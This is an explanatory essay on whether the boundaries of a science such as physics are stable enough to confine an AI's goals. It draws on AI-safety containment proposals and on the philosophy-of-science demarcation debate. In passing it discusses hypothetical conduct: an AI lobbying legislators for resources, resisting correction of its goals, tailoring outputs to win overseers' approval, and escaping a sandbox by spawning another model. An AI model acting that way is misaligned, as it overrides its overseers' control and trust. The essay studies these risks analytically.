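# Whether the boundaries of scientific fields are stable enough to limit an AI's goals

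## The proposal to confine an AI to one science

Confining an AI to one science is a proposal in AI safety, the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. In its simplest form, engineers build a system that aims only at results in a single discipline, such as physics. Such a system would have no stake in elections, money or who runs the laboratory, so supporters hope it would have no reason to interfere with any of them. This hope depends on the system being able to recognise the boundary between physics and everything else, and on that boundary staying fixed.

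Versions of the idea go back at least to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that surveyed ways of controlling a machine much cleverer than people. One method, "domesticity", is to give the AI goals that limit the range of things it wants to interfere with, according to *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to the chapter. More recently, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposed that Microsoft build superhuman systems for particular domains, with medicine prominent among them, and said that this "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges". (Alignment is the work of making an AI's aims fit those of the people it serves.) Suleyman cites a diagnostic system that solved 85% of a medical journal's case challenges, where human doctors manage about 20% at best. This is good evidence that a focused system can be very capable, but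 it doesn't show whether such a system is safe. Another of his proposed domains, a personal companion that helps people to learn, act and feel supported, is so broad that it hardly counts as a domain.

### What it means for an AI to have a goal

A program can have a goal, in the sense that matters here, without having feelings. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition on which a system has a goal to the extent that one can predict its behaviour well by assuming it pursues that goal. In the usual example of a mouse in a maze, a mouse that turns at random scores zero for the goal of reaching the cheese, and one that always takes the best route gets the maximum score. "The AI wants X" is shorthand for a prediction of this kind.

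The definition has a gap, because without the cheese every route is equally good, and a wandering mouse fits the hypothesis as well as any mouse could. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related criticism that safety researchers have often interpreted goal-directedness as a propensity to achieve a goal, which doesn't separate how strongly a system pursues a goal from how able it is to achieve it. An AI that has never strayed outside physics may be unwilling or unable to do so, and its record would look the same in either case.

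An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book, John Danaher describes final goals as the ones to which an agent tailors everything else it does. A physicist-AI's final goal might be to find the mass of some particle, and one of its instrumental goals might be to have a working detector.

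Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a very small case of this by putting a language model in a grid where it needed a key to unlock a door and reach the goal square. It succeeded in all 100 runs. Then they removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that were not on a best route went towards it. This is one fairly small model in a toy world, and it may simply have learned from its training text that keys are worth having. But seeing an agent head for a key is not enough to tell an observer whether the key is a means, an end or a distraction.

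Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a very intelligent system could care about one narrow thing. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. His examples include an AI that only counts the grains of sand on Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi for ever. He thinks simple goals like these would be easier to build in than a human set of values. A superhuman AI physicist with no other interests is therefore at least possible, though the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not what engineers would find easy. Bostrom also argues that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as gaining resources, which is known as instrumental convergence. Physics is harder to specify as a goal than calculating pi, because a short program can check a digit of pi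 but no comparable program can check whether a result belongs to physics.

Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer could tell which of two goals an agent has when one goal is the same as the other plus one more condition. A tennis player who wants to win and one who wants to win in under an hour may play the same match. Likewise, an AI that wants results in physics and an AI that wants results in physics plus a little neighbouring chemistry will behave alike until they meet a problem that the two goals require them to treat differently. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well a formal model fits the system. Arghal and colleagues are more hopeful about examining a model's internal activity, from which they could decode a rough map of the grid, including the approximate position of the goal. But a goal on a grid has a definite position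 to compare the map with, and the boundary of a science may not.

### Limits on goals, on knowledge and on actions

"Confine the AI to physics" can mean three things. A goal limit restricts what the AI wants. A knowledge limit restricts what it learns or thinks about. An action limit restricts what it may do, whatever it wants or knows.

An AI could be confined to physics by limiting its goals, its knowledge or its actions. If only its goals are limited, it may read newspapers and know the science minister's name, but it cares about her only so far as she affects physics. The weak point of this limit is that a minister who controls the budget for accelerators affects physics a good deal. If only its knowledge is limited, it has never come across a newspaper, but its goals are left unspecified. If only its actions are limited, it may know everything and want anything, but it can only print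 equations on a screen. The weak point of this limit is that somebody will read the equations and perhaps build what they describe.

Bostrom's book sorts methods of control in much the same way. Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) contrasts limiting what an AI can do, "whatever its motivations might be", with choosing its motivations. The two methods can be used together, since an AI could be in a sealed room and also have no wish to leave. Suleyman appears to want both, as he asks for specific domains and "real restrictions on autonomy".

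*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, makes the more drastic proposal of removing an AI's goals instead of narrowing them. Its "Scientist AI" forms hypotheses about the world and uses them to calculate the probabilities of answers to questions. The system has no lasting goals that could drive a plan, and its only "actions" are those calculations. Bengio and colleagues accept that agency comes in degrees and that such a system might acquire some by accident. But their design does not require a clear boundary around physics. A Scientist AI could answer questions about politics as readily as questions about physics, because its safety would rest on its having nothing to gain from the answers.

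### STEM AI

The best-known knowledge limit is the proposal that Hubinger (2020) named STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Engineers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which inspect what goes on inside a neural network, to make sure that the model's reasoning stays within these subjects. The purpose is to avoid the dangers of an AI that models human beings. Hubinger warns that supporters of each proposal might not endorse his version of it.

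He assesses all eleven proposals on four criteria. *Outer alignment* is whether people would like a model that pursued the objective its training rewards. *Inner alignment* is whether training will produce a model that pursues that objective. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

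STEM AI does badly on outer alignment. Hubinger thinks the best possible solvers of STEM problems would likely acquire instrumental goals that put them at odds with humans. Limiting an AI's goal to science would therefore not be enough, in his view, to make it harmless. He hopes that the inner workings of a real model, kept ignorant of people, will never develop such goals.

He argues that the sandbox may not ensure inner alignment, because a model that considers only STEM problems could, in solving them, create a second model that considers other things. He suggests two possible remedies but leaves open which is right. The first is to stop the model from running any internal search for ways to meet an objective. The second is to allow only myopic searches, in which the model judges an output against a fixed standard and ignores the output's consequences. He thinks either might be easier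 in a system that does not model people, because modelling an agent makes a model more likely to become one.

He wrote that training competitiveness would depend on how hard STEM problems turned out to be for machine learning compared with language or robotics. In 2020 he could point to progress in theorem proving and protein folding. The strongest models in mathematics and science are now general ones, trained on a large share of the public internet, including material about people. A laboratory that wanted to build a real STEM AI today would have to give up the advantage of that broader training.

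Hubinger considers performance competitiveness one of the proposal's biggest sticking points, because so much of what people want from AI lies outside STEM. But he notes that solving "purely STEM" problems, such as protein folding and nanotechnology, could bring enormous economic gains and perhaps a decisive strategic advantage. A STEM AI could not help align the next AI, since that work requires thinking about humans. The technology it produced might therefore make advanced AI much easier to build without making it safer. Using the system to work on whole-brain emulation, the copying of a brain into software, might help, though Hubinger is unsure.

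A neighbouring proposal on Hubinger's list limits the agent without referring to any science. The agent learns to halt when a situation differs too much from those in its training. This removes the need to define physics, but someone must still specify how different a situation has to be before the agent halts.

### Why leave people out

Hubinger refers readers to "Thoughts on Human Models", a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, for the case against modelling humans. Much of their case concerns how to check an AI's work. Suppose that planners ask an AI to design a city's transit system and first test it on invented cities, where its designs look good. If the AI knows a great deal about transport and very little about planners, the designs most likely look good because they are good. But if it also has an accurate model of what planners approve of, the designs may look good only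 because the AI tailored them to win approval, and the planners cannot rule this out by examining them more closely.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary bugs. If a programmer gets a sign wrong in an AI that values solved puzzles, the mistake is unlikely to have much to do with people. The same error in an AI that has learned human preferences makes it aim at what people most dislike. OpenAI's researchers had a harmless case of this while fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, and because human raters had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during the training run, so they didn't discover the problem until it was over. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a good model of human psychology makes deception easier, and that a detailed enough simulation of a person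 might be able to suffer.

They grant that it is hard to keep an AI ignorant of people, because even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. It is also not obvious how anyone would use a superb theorem-prover to make the future better.

The main counterargument is that an AI confined to one science is harder for humans to oversee. A supervisor who marks only its final answers reveals little about herself, but the AI may then reach those answers by reasoning that she cannot follow and would not accept. If she also marks the reasoning, she gains some control over it, but every mark reveals something about how she thinks. This would add almost nothing to what a marketing AI already learns about people from its task. A physics AI might otherwise stay ignorant of people, and it could learn most of what it knows about them from these marks.

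Defenders of the approach reply that it needs only a rough boundary between thoughts about physics and thoughts about people. The two are very different, and overseers might learn to tell them apart. Distinguishing honest from manipulative thinking about people looks much harder. This reply seems fair for systems somewhat above human ability, but it is weaker for systems far above it, because an AI with goals of its own would have reason to learn about the people around it and could do so quickly.

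This argument requires a clear boundary between physics and subjects that involve people, but not between physics and every other science. An AI that moved from physics into inorganic chemistry would keep nearly all the benefit, but it would lose that benefit if it moved into economics.

### Five requirements for a boundary

A limit on an AI's goals, or any other limit that relies on the word "physics", needs a boundary that people can apply and agree on. The boundary must also stay the same over time, hold even when the AI would gain by crossing it, and exclude the outcomes people fear.

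A boundary is *decidable* if some procedure gives a yes or no answer for each case. Under a goal limit, the AI itself must be able to run the procedure, while under an action limit it is enough that its operators can. For example, a physicist could classify predicting a protein's folded shape from the forces between its atoms as physics, and a biologist could classify it as biology. An AI whose goals are limited to physics needs to determine whether the task falls within them.

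A field's boundary is *agreed* if competent judges give the same answer about what falls inside it. Some universities teach astronomy in the physics department, and others give it a separate department. Staff at either kind of university can say at once which department a course on the spectra of stars belongs to, so each has a decidable boundary, but the two boundaries differ.

The boundaries between sciences also change over time. In 1908 Ernest Rutherford received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on the disintegration of elements and on radioactive substances, much of which students now learn as nuclear physics. An AI with "physics" as its final goal would have to keep the old boundary of the field or follow the new one, and its makers would want to know which. Bostrom argues that an agent ordinarily has reason to protect its present final goals from change, so the AI might also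 resist correction.

When everyone respects a boundary, the reason may be that nobody benefits from moving it. A boundary is *firm* if it holds even when the AI would benefit from moving it. Suppose an AI wants to find a heavy particle and needs a larger accelerator, which only a legislature can fund. Hardly anyone today would call lobbying a part of experimental physics, but an AI that could get an accelerator by lobbying would have a motive to call it that.

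The remaining requirement is that the boundary exclude dangerous work, which even a sharp boundary may fail to do. Designing a fission bomb requires calculating how neutrons multiply in a mass of plutonium. That calculation is physics by any procedure and in any department, it has been physics for as long as anyone has known how to do it, and an AI gains nothing by misdescribing it. The boundary therefore meets every other requirement in this case, yet bomb design still falls within the permitted field. Hubinger's sandbox has the same problem, because his example of a "purely STEM" problem is nanotechnology, and the technology that would bring the economic gains could also do the damage.

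A boundary can also be in exactly the right place but useless because nobody can apply it. "Physics that nobody can turn to harm" is such a boundary. When James Chadwick identified the neutron in 1932, he had no test that could determine whether his discovery fit that description.

### Three lines that pass for one

The "boundary of physics" can mean any of three distinctions. The first is between pure and applied work, such as measuring how readily a uranium nucleus splits and building a reactor. The second is between one science and another, as when a physicist and a chemist both consider the bond between two hydrogen atoms part of their field. The third is between science and non-science, such as physics and astrology.

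Agreement about one boundary of a field doesn't settle the others. Practically every physicist would exclude astrology from physics, but that doesn't help decide whether the hydrogen bond belongs to physics or chemistry, or whether a reactor belongs to physics or engineering. The proposals also depend on different boundaries. Hubinger's sandbox includes both science and engineering, so it needs an outer boundary around STEM but none between physics and chemistry or between pure and applied work. Limiting an AI's goals to physics requires a boundary between sciences and, if the AI's makers hope to keep reactors and bombs out of its interests, one between pure and applied work as well.

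Confining an AI to physics first requires a boundary between science and non-science, since whatever is not science is not physics. Philosophers have worked longest on this boundary, looking for a demarcation criterion, a test that a theory or practice must pass to count as science.

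## Whether a criterion can separate science from everything else

The best-known demarcation criterion is Karl Popper's falsifiability, which holds that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it. In *Science*, a lecture on his own work, Popper (1957) traces the idea to Vienna in 1919, where the students he knew were excited about the theories of Einstein, Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler. He wanted to know why Einstein's theory seemed so different from the other three, which reminded him of astrology. He was not asking which theories were true. He knew that science often errs and that a pseudoscience may happen to hit on the truth, and few in his circle would have said that they believed Einstein's theory.

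### Popper's test at work

Einstein's theory of gravitation implies that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars near its edge should appear slightly farther from it. The sun's glare normally hides these stars, but astronomers can photograph them during a total eclipse, photograph them again at night, and compare their positions. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. If light is a stream of particles, Newton's physics gives a shift about half as large, so the photographs could have contradicted Einstein by showing either no shift or one that was too small.

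If a theory T predicts an observation O, then T implies O. Seeing O does not prove T, because another theory might also imply O. But if O fails to appear, T is false.

Adler's theory attributed behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper imagines a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save the child. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would count against the theory, and he came to see this as a weakness, although the theory's admirers considered it a great strength.

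Popper thought that the early predictions of Marx's theory of history about the coming revolution were testable, and that they had failed. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed. Popper admits that anyone can rescue a theory in this way, but says that the theory then loses its scientific standing.

Falsifiability would be a poor limit for a physics AI even if it did everything Popper wanted. The claim that a certain minister will vote for a new accelerator if a scientist flatters her is falsifiable, since somebody can flatter her and see how she votes. The criterion excludes pure mathematics, however. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of a book he published in German in 1934, Popper set out to separate the empirical sciences from mathematics and logic as well as from metaphysics. An AI that cared only about falsifiable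 claims could therefore take an interest in manipulating ministers but not in proving the theorems physicists use. Popper was not trying to keep anybody away from politics, but his boundary fails the requirement of excluding the outcomes people fear.

It also has trouble with the requirement of decidability. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never test a theory by itself. Eddington's photographs tested Einstein's theory together with assumptions about telescopes and cameras. If a prediction that depends on both the theory and the assumptions fails, it follows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false.

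The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* illustrates the difficulty with two planets. When astronomers found Uranus off its predicted path, they kept Newton's mechanics, and Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Observers found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found, and astronomers eventually replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's. Astronomers could not have used falsifiability to know in advance that Le Verrier's approach would work for Uranus but not for Mercury. A defender of Popper can answer that both guesses were respectable because anyone with a good telescope could check them. That seems right, but somebody still has to judge how many such guesses a theory may have before it counts as refuted.

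### Laudan's history of failed criteria

Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, argued that philosophers should stop searching for a criterion. He was responding to a trial over a 1981 Arkansas law that gave "creation science" equal time with evolution in schools. The philosopher Michael Ruse testified that creationism was not science, partly because nobody could falsify it, and the judge agreed. Laudan did not want creationism in schools either, but he thought the argument was bad because creationists make claims that can be falsified and have been, such as that the Earth is a few thousand years old.

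His history starts with Aristotle, who had two tests for a science. Its first principles had to be certain, and it had to explain things by their causes. A shipbuilder knows that sealed wood floats but need not know why, so by the second test shipbuilding is a craft rather than a science.

Mathematical astronomy failed both tests. By the time of Ptolemy, in the second century, astronomers had largely stopped trying to derive the planets' movements from the nature of the heavens. They used geometrical models to predict where the planets would be and checked the predictions against the sky. The models did not explain what caused the movements, and they could not provide certainty, because everyone knew that a model that matched past observations might not match later ones. Until the beginning of the seventeenth century, the predominant view was that mathematical astronomy was not a science.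 Laudan adds that much of the controversy over Copernicus and Kepler arose because they claimed to be making it a science again.

Changes in the definition of science are a problem for anyone who wants a boundary that stays the same over time. An AI built in 1500 to pursue only science, as scholars then defined it, would not have tried to work out where Mars would be the next month. Astronomers were already checking calculated positions against the sky, which is now a textbook example of good science.

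Later criteria did not last either. Galileo declined to speculate about why bodies fall, and Newton described gravity without knowing its cause. Both still called their work science because they took their results to be certain. By the middle of the nineteenth century, most thinkers accepted that any scientific theory might need correcting, so certainty also failed as a criterion. Philosophers turned to "the scientific method" instead but could not agree what it was. Some wanted rules of induction, others wanted theories restricted to observable things, and others cared only about surprising predictions. Rules such as "avoid *ad hoc* hypotheses" were too vague for anyone to tell when a scientist had broken them.

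In the 1920s and 1930s the logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna, proposed that a statement is scientific if observation could verify it conclusively. But a universal law covers more cases than anyone can observe, so this criterion excludes the law of gravitation. If partial verification is enough, the claim that the Earth is flat also counts as scientific, since it is easy to describe observations that would support it.

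Philosophers dispute what to conclude from so many failed criteria. In *The Demarcation Problem*, Pigliucci sees this history as progress, because each generation tried the obvious answer, found what was wrong with it and moved to a better one. This view is reasonable, since a run of failures doesn't prove that the next attempt will fail. But if philosophers keep improving the criterion, an AI built around last century's version will go on using an outdated one.

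### What Laudan asked of a criterion

Laudan set three conditions for a criterion. It must fit existing usage closely enough that physics and chemistry count as sciences. It must also identify an epistemic difference, a difference in how well science supports its claims. A criterion based on salaries would be of no philosophical interest, even if scientists earn more than other people. Finally, it must be precise enough that people can tell whether a given activity satisfies it.

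Laudan also asked for conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. If conditions are only necessary, we can reject whatever fails them, but we can say only that physics, which passes, might be a science. If they are only sufficient, we can accept whatever passes, but astrology, which fails, is left in what he calls a "twilight zone", because it might still be a science. A court would need both kinds of condition to say that evolution is science and creationism is not.

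By this standard Popper's criterion is too generous. Flat-Earthers, astrologers and searchers for Bigfoot all count as scientific if they can name some observation, however unlikely, that would change their minds. The criterion also has trouble counting the claim that there are atoms as scientific, since no search could show that there are none anywhere. Popper allowed that testability comes in degrees, but Laudan replies that Popper's account cannot rank physics above astrology, because it can compare two theories only when one entails the other, and relativity does not entail astrology. Even if the comparison were possible, being easy to test does not make a theory worth believing.

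Boudry (2013), in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, thinks it is easy to stop the refutability criterion from admitting too many theories, by also requiring that a theory has survived repeated attempts to refute it. Popper himself called such theories "corroborated". This added requirement excludes the flat-Earth theory.

Laudan also objects to defining science as well-tested claims, because a scientist who proposes an untested conjecture would then not be doing science. This objection matters more for a research AI than for a textbook, which contains mostly settled results. The AI would spend much of its time on untested ideas, and it could not use a criterion that depends on test results to decide which ones to work on.

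Well-tested claims also occur outside science. Carpenters know that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint, and historians have good evidence that Bacon did not write Shakespeare's plays. Laudan thinks that claims like these have better support than many of the assumptions of cosmology. He rejects progress as a criterion because military strategists can also claim to know more than they did a century ago, while some sciences have made no progress for decades. He also rejects the idea that later scientific theories always preserve earlier ones as special cases, because many do not.

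He concludes that the sciences are too varied for any epistemic criterion to fit. Some scientific theories are well tested and others are not, some branches are growing quickly and others are stagnant, and the same is true outside science. He admits that he cannot prove that no criterion is possible, but he thinks we should ask whether a claim has good evidence behind it instead of whether it is scientific.

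Many philosophers came to agree with him about the criterion. In a survey of 176 members of the Philosophy of Science Association, published in 1997, 89% thought that science has no universal demarcation criterion (cited in Bárdos and Tuboly, *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem*, 2025).

### Science as a family of activities

Pigliucci accepts that nobody has found necessary and sufficient conditions for being science, but he denies that we need them. He thinks the word "science" works the way Ludwig Wittgenstein said the word "game" does. No single feature is common to all games. Many have a winner, for example, but not all do. Games resemble one another as members of a family do, with one feature linking some and another linking others. People still learn the word from examples and use it without trouble.

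He sketches a map of fields with two axes, empirical support and theoretical understanding. Particle physics and evolutionary biology score high on both. Much of social science has plenty of data but little unified theory. Superstring physics, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, has sophisticated mathematics but, when he wrote, had no connection to new evidence. Astrology scores low on both. He thinks other measures matter too, and he expects each of these two to break down into several more.

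The map fits Laudan's own concession that people largely agree about the clear cases. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson finds it puzzling that they agree so well about particular cases when they disagree almost completely about the criteria. Thomas Kuhn and Popper, for example, both excluded astrology from science, but for different reasons. Kuhn rejected Popper's reason because astrologers had made many predictions that plainly failed. He excluded astrology because astrologers, unlike astronomers, never had research puzzles to solve.

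Some cases are clearly science and others clearly are not, even if the border between them is vague. Boudry's chapter takes its title from a Norse story in which the god Loki loses a bet and owes some dwarfs his head. Loki says they may take the head but must not touch his neck, and he keeps both because nobody can agree where one ends and the other begins. It would be the same mistake to say that astrology might be a science because nobody can classify string theory.

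This is a good reply to Laudan, but it gives less help with an AI. A philosopher can be content with clear examples, but an AI confined to science has to decide whether whatever it is considering doing next counts as science. Research tends to lead it to unclear cases, because usage is least settled for new ideas and new combinations of fields. How often an AI would meet such cases depends on its work. One that only measured the masses of known particles might never meet any, while one that looked for a theory of quantum gravity would meet them straight away.

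Pigliucci suggests that fuzzy logic, in which a thing can belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1, could make the family resemblance rigorous. He grants that people would argue about how to measure the degrees. Even if they agreed that particle physics scores 0.9 and some doubtful field scores 0.3, an engineer would still have to turn the scores into a limit on an AI's goals. One way is to set a threshold, such as 0.5. That would be precise, but it would put fields that score 0.49 and 0.51 on opposite sides for no good reason.

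The other way is to have the AI multiply the importance of each result by the degree to which its field is scientific. A result of importance 10 in particle physics is then worth 9, and a result of importance 50 in the doubtful field is worth 15, so the AI prefers the doubtful field. The AI will cross the boundary whenever the gain is large enough, so the boundary fails one of the five requirements, that it be firm.

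### Scoring a field on many criteria

Other philosophers have proposed longer checklists. Mario Bunge listed ten components of a scientific field, including a trained research community, a society that tolerates research, up-to-date mathematics, and a growing stock of testable knowledge. Martin Mahner adopted the list but treated its items as indicators of science, so a field does not need all of them. If a field must satisfy at least seven of the ten, Bárdos and Tuboly note, there are 176 combinations that would make it a science, though some may never occur.

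A list like this can accommodate different kinds of science. Palaeontologists cannot rerun the extinction of the dinosaurs, so they do badly on reproducible experiments, but they can make up for it on other criteria. The same leniency also helps parapsychology. In the 1930s and 1940s J. B. Rhine's school tested telepathy with strict experimental protocols and complex statistics, and it satisfied several of the usual criteria.

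Someone also has to choose the cutoff of seven. Damian Fernandez-Beanato proposes setting it by the clear sciences that score lowest. This is a sensible way to calibrate a test, but people must agree on which fields are clear sciences before they apply it. If they later added a weaker field to that list, the cutoff would drop for every other field.

Angelo Fasce objects that gradual criteria leave practical decisions open. A funding agency needs to know when a project is close enough to pseudoscience to worry about, and two officials could use the same scale to justify opposite answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is unavoidable, and that officials must use their best judgement in borderline cases and accept that they may be mistaken. That is fair advice for officials, who can reconsider next year. But if a limit on an AI worked this way, the AI would decide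 borderline cases using the same judgement the limit was supposed to constrain.

Several of the criteria are also about people. Paul Thagard, an early advocate of this approach, argued that whether something is a science depends on the theory, the community that holds it and the historical context. On this view, astrology could be a reasonable pursuit for Kepler and a pseudoscience now. An AI would therefore need to know a good deal about scientists and the period it was working in to work out whether it was doing science. This is a problem for Hubinger's STEM AI, which is supposed to know as little as possible about people. Engineers could apply the criteria when choosing its training problems, but the system could not apply them itself.

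### Boudry's two problems

Boudry argues that Laudan conflated two problems. The genuine demarcation problem is to separate science from pseudoscience, and it matters because the answer affects what we should believe. The other, territorial demarcation, is to separate science from philosophy, history, mathematics or everyday reasoning, which are all respectable. It amounts to a classification of knowledge or a division of labour.

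He finds the confusion in Laudan's own examples. Laudan objects that Popper's criterion admits the flat Earth, which is an objection to admitting bad ideas. Laudan also objects that "well tested" admits the claim that Bacon did not write Shakespeare, but that claim is well supported, so a criterion meant to exclude bad ideas should admit it. This reply seems right and removes a good part of Laudan's case against separating sense from nonsense, but it doesn't show how to keep literary history out of science.

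Boudry identifies pseudoscience by looking at how its defenders avoid being proved wrong. Some creationists say that evolution cannot cross the boundary between biblical "kinds", then adjust what counts as a kind to suit the argument. Parapsychologists have blamed failed experiments on the presence of sceptics. Laudan had objected that this sort of evasion is a fault in the believers, not in the theory. Boudry answers that the two often cannot be separated in such cases, since the belief that telepathy fails around sceptics is part of the theory as well as an excuse. If he is right, an AI trying to detect pseudoscience must examine how people have defended a claim as well as the claim itself.

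The people who drew the boundary in the example of biblical kinds moved it because they had something to gain, which also suggests that such boundaries may not be firm.

Boudry doubts that territorial demarcation, the attempt to separate science from fields such as philosophy, can succeed, and he has little interest in it. He compares separating science from philosophy to separating the flour from the sugar in a cake. Scientific theories rest on philosophical assumptions, and good philosophy uses scientific results. Scientific reasoning also overlaps with everyday reasoning, since a mechanic who works out why a car won't start is testing hypotheses. Pseudoscience is easier to separate from science because no genuine science depends on it.

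### Drawing a line by decision

A boundary around physics is territorial, meaning that it separates physics from fields such as chemistry, engineering and economics, which are not pseudosciences. An AI that moved into those fields would not be making a mistake about evidence. The debate between Popper, Laudan and their critics therefore concerns a different boundary from the one the AI safety proposal most needs. Boudry thinks territorial boundaries neither need nor allow more than a rough, pragmatic solution.

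He neglects territorial lines partly because they don't tell us what to believe. That reason doesn't apply to AI safety, since an engineer who wants to keep an AI out of politics isn't looking for advice on what to believe. Good evidence is also no guide to safety. The physics behind a working warhead is sound, while a design for a perpetual-motion machine is bad physics but poses little danger. He also neglects these lines because science is mixed up with philosophy, and that reason does apply, because physics is mixed up with mathematics and engineering in much the same way.

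*Pluralism and the Problems of Demarcation* argues that different purposes call for different criteria. A court wants established science, so it has reason to ask whether a theory is well confirmed. An agency that funds research should not ask this, because the research has yet to be done. The essay also distinguishes whether something is scientific from whether it belongs to a particular field. "Biology" can mean a subject matter or a scientific discipline. Creation science makes claims about living things, so it belongs to biology in the first sense but not the second. The perpetual-motion machine likewise belongs to physics only as a subject matter.

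If the criterion should suit its purpose, an engineer can reconsider Laudan's requirements. The engineer can entirely drop the requirement that the criterion mark an epistemic difference between science and everything else, because a boundary meant to limit an AI need not separate better-supported claims from worse ones.

We can partly drop the requirement that a criterion match how people already use the word "science". Laudan says that Plato and Aristotle were free to decide what "science" meant because there were few developed sciences that their definitions could conflict with. In 1934, Popper criticised the positivists for trying to discover a difference in the nature of things instead of proposing "a suitable convention". Wittgenstein, quoted by Pigliucci, says that we can draw a boundary "for a special purpose". An engineer could therefore stipulate that an AI is to care only about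 the values of 500 listed physical quantities, and the stipulation would be legitimate even if a physicist would have chosen a different 500.

It is easier to get people to agree on a stipulated list of what counts as physics than on what physics is. But the list still has to follow ordinary usage to some extent. If it left out heat, the AI would be of little use to physicists. If it included the yield of a warhead, a public that had been told the AI was "confined to physics" would have been badly misled.

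A criterion for science still has to be precise, and an engineer using it to limit an AI's goals needs more precision than Laudan did. A philosopher can set string theory aside as a hard case, but an AI that encounters a hard case will still do something.

The demand for necessary and sufficient conditions becomes easier to meet when the aim is to limit an AI's goals. Laudan rejected merely sufficient conditions because they leave the status of whatever fails them undecided. An engineer can decide it by permitting only the questions that meet the conditions, whether or not a physicist would call the rest physics. The conditions are then necessary for permission as well as sufficient.

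A fixed list excludes more physics as time passes. A list of permitted particles drawn up in 1930 would have excluded the neutron, which Chadwick discovered two years later. Because the list stayed the same, nuclear physicists would soon have wanted to revise it, and whoever had the power to add the neutron could have added other things too.

A stipulated rule also has to use words, and they may be no clearer than "physics". For example, it is unclear whether the price of uranium counts as a physical quantity if it depends on how much of the metal is in the ground. An engineer would need terms with sharper boundaries than the field itself has. The rule could refer to the objects that physicists study, or to whatever scientists themselves treat as their territory. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied the second of these instead of looking for a criterion.

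## Whether physics can be defined by its subject matter

Dictionaries usually define physics as the study of matter, energy and the laws that govern them. An AI could apply this definition by asking what a question is about, without considering how anyone would test the answer. But almost everything an AI could affect consists of matter, so the definition would exclude very little. Even a minister who controls an accelerator's budget would fall under it, since she has mass and gives off about 100 watts of heat.

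The AI's own hardware also falls within the definition. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a realistic agent as made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings. An AI that studied matter could take a legitimate interest in the chips it runs on and the switch that turns them off.

### Levels of matter

In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, Oppenheim and Putnam (1958) sorted the objects of science into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Anything above the lowest level breaks down into things on the level below, as a cell does into molecules. Each level includes all the higher ones, because whatever is made of cells is also made of atoms. A physicist who speaks about all physical objects is therefore also speaking about living things, though "not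 qua living things".

Oppenheim and Putnam wanted to show how all the sciences might one day become one. On their account, one theory reduces another if it explains every observation that the other explains and is at least as well systematised, which means roughly that any added complexity is justified by added explanation. In a micro-reduction, the more basic science studies the parts of the things that the other science studies. Micro-reductions form chains. If neurons explain psychology, biochemistry explains neurons and atomic physics explains biochemistry, then atomic physics explains psychology in principle, even though nobody could work out one person's behaviour from her particles. Oppenheim and Putnam considered this unity a reasonable working hypothesis, though they did not think science had achieved it or was certain to. If they were right, an AI that wanted to know everything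 physics can explain would also want to know about social events such as elections.

A boundary based on the levels would be fairly easy to apply, but it would fail the requirement of excluding the outcomes people fear. Oppenheim and Putnam call the highest level to which a thing belongs its "proper" level, so a rule might let an AI care only about things whose proper level is molecules or lower. This would exclude the minister, who is a living thing, and her party, which is a social group. But their own example of an object on the molecular level is a phone booth. Ballot papers, banknotes and warheads belong there too, and an AI that cared only about ballot papers could still want to change what is on them.

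Oppenheim and Putnam also saw that objects alone cannot separate the sciences. Anyone could "explain" why water is transparent by inventing a property, Tran, that an atom has if it belongs to a transparent substance, and then saying that all the atoms in water have Tran. To exclude such tricks, they give each level a list of the theoretical terms that scientists currently and normally use for things on that level. The list for particles includes position in space and time, mass-energy and electric charge. On this approach the minister's mass belongs to physics and her vote does not, because the boundary separates ways of describing things.

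### Kinds that physics lacks

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) gave a reason to think that a boundary between physics and the other sciences exists in nature. The special sciences are those other than basic physics, such as psychology and economics. Fodor accepted that every event they discuss is also a physical event, a view he called token physicalism, but he denied that the categories of the special sciences match those of physics.

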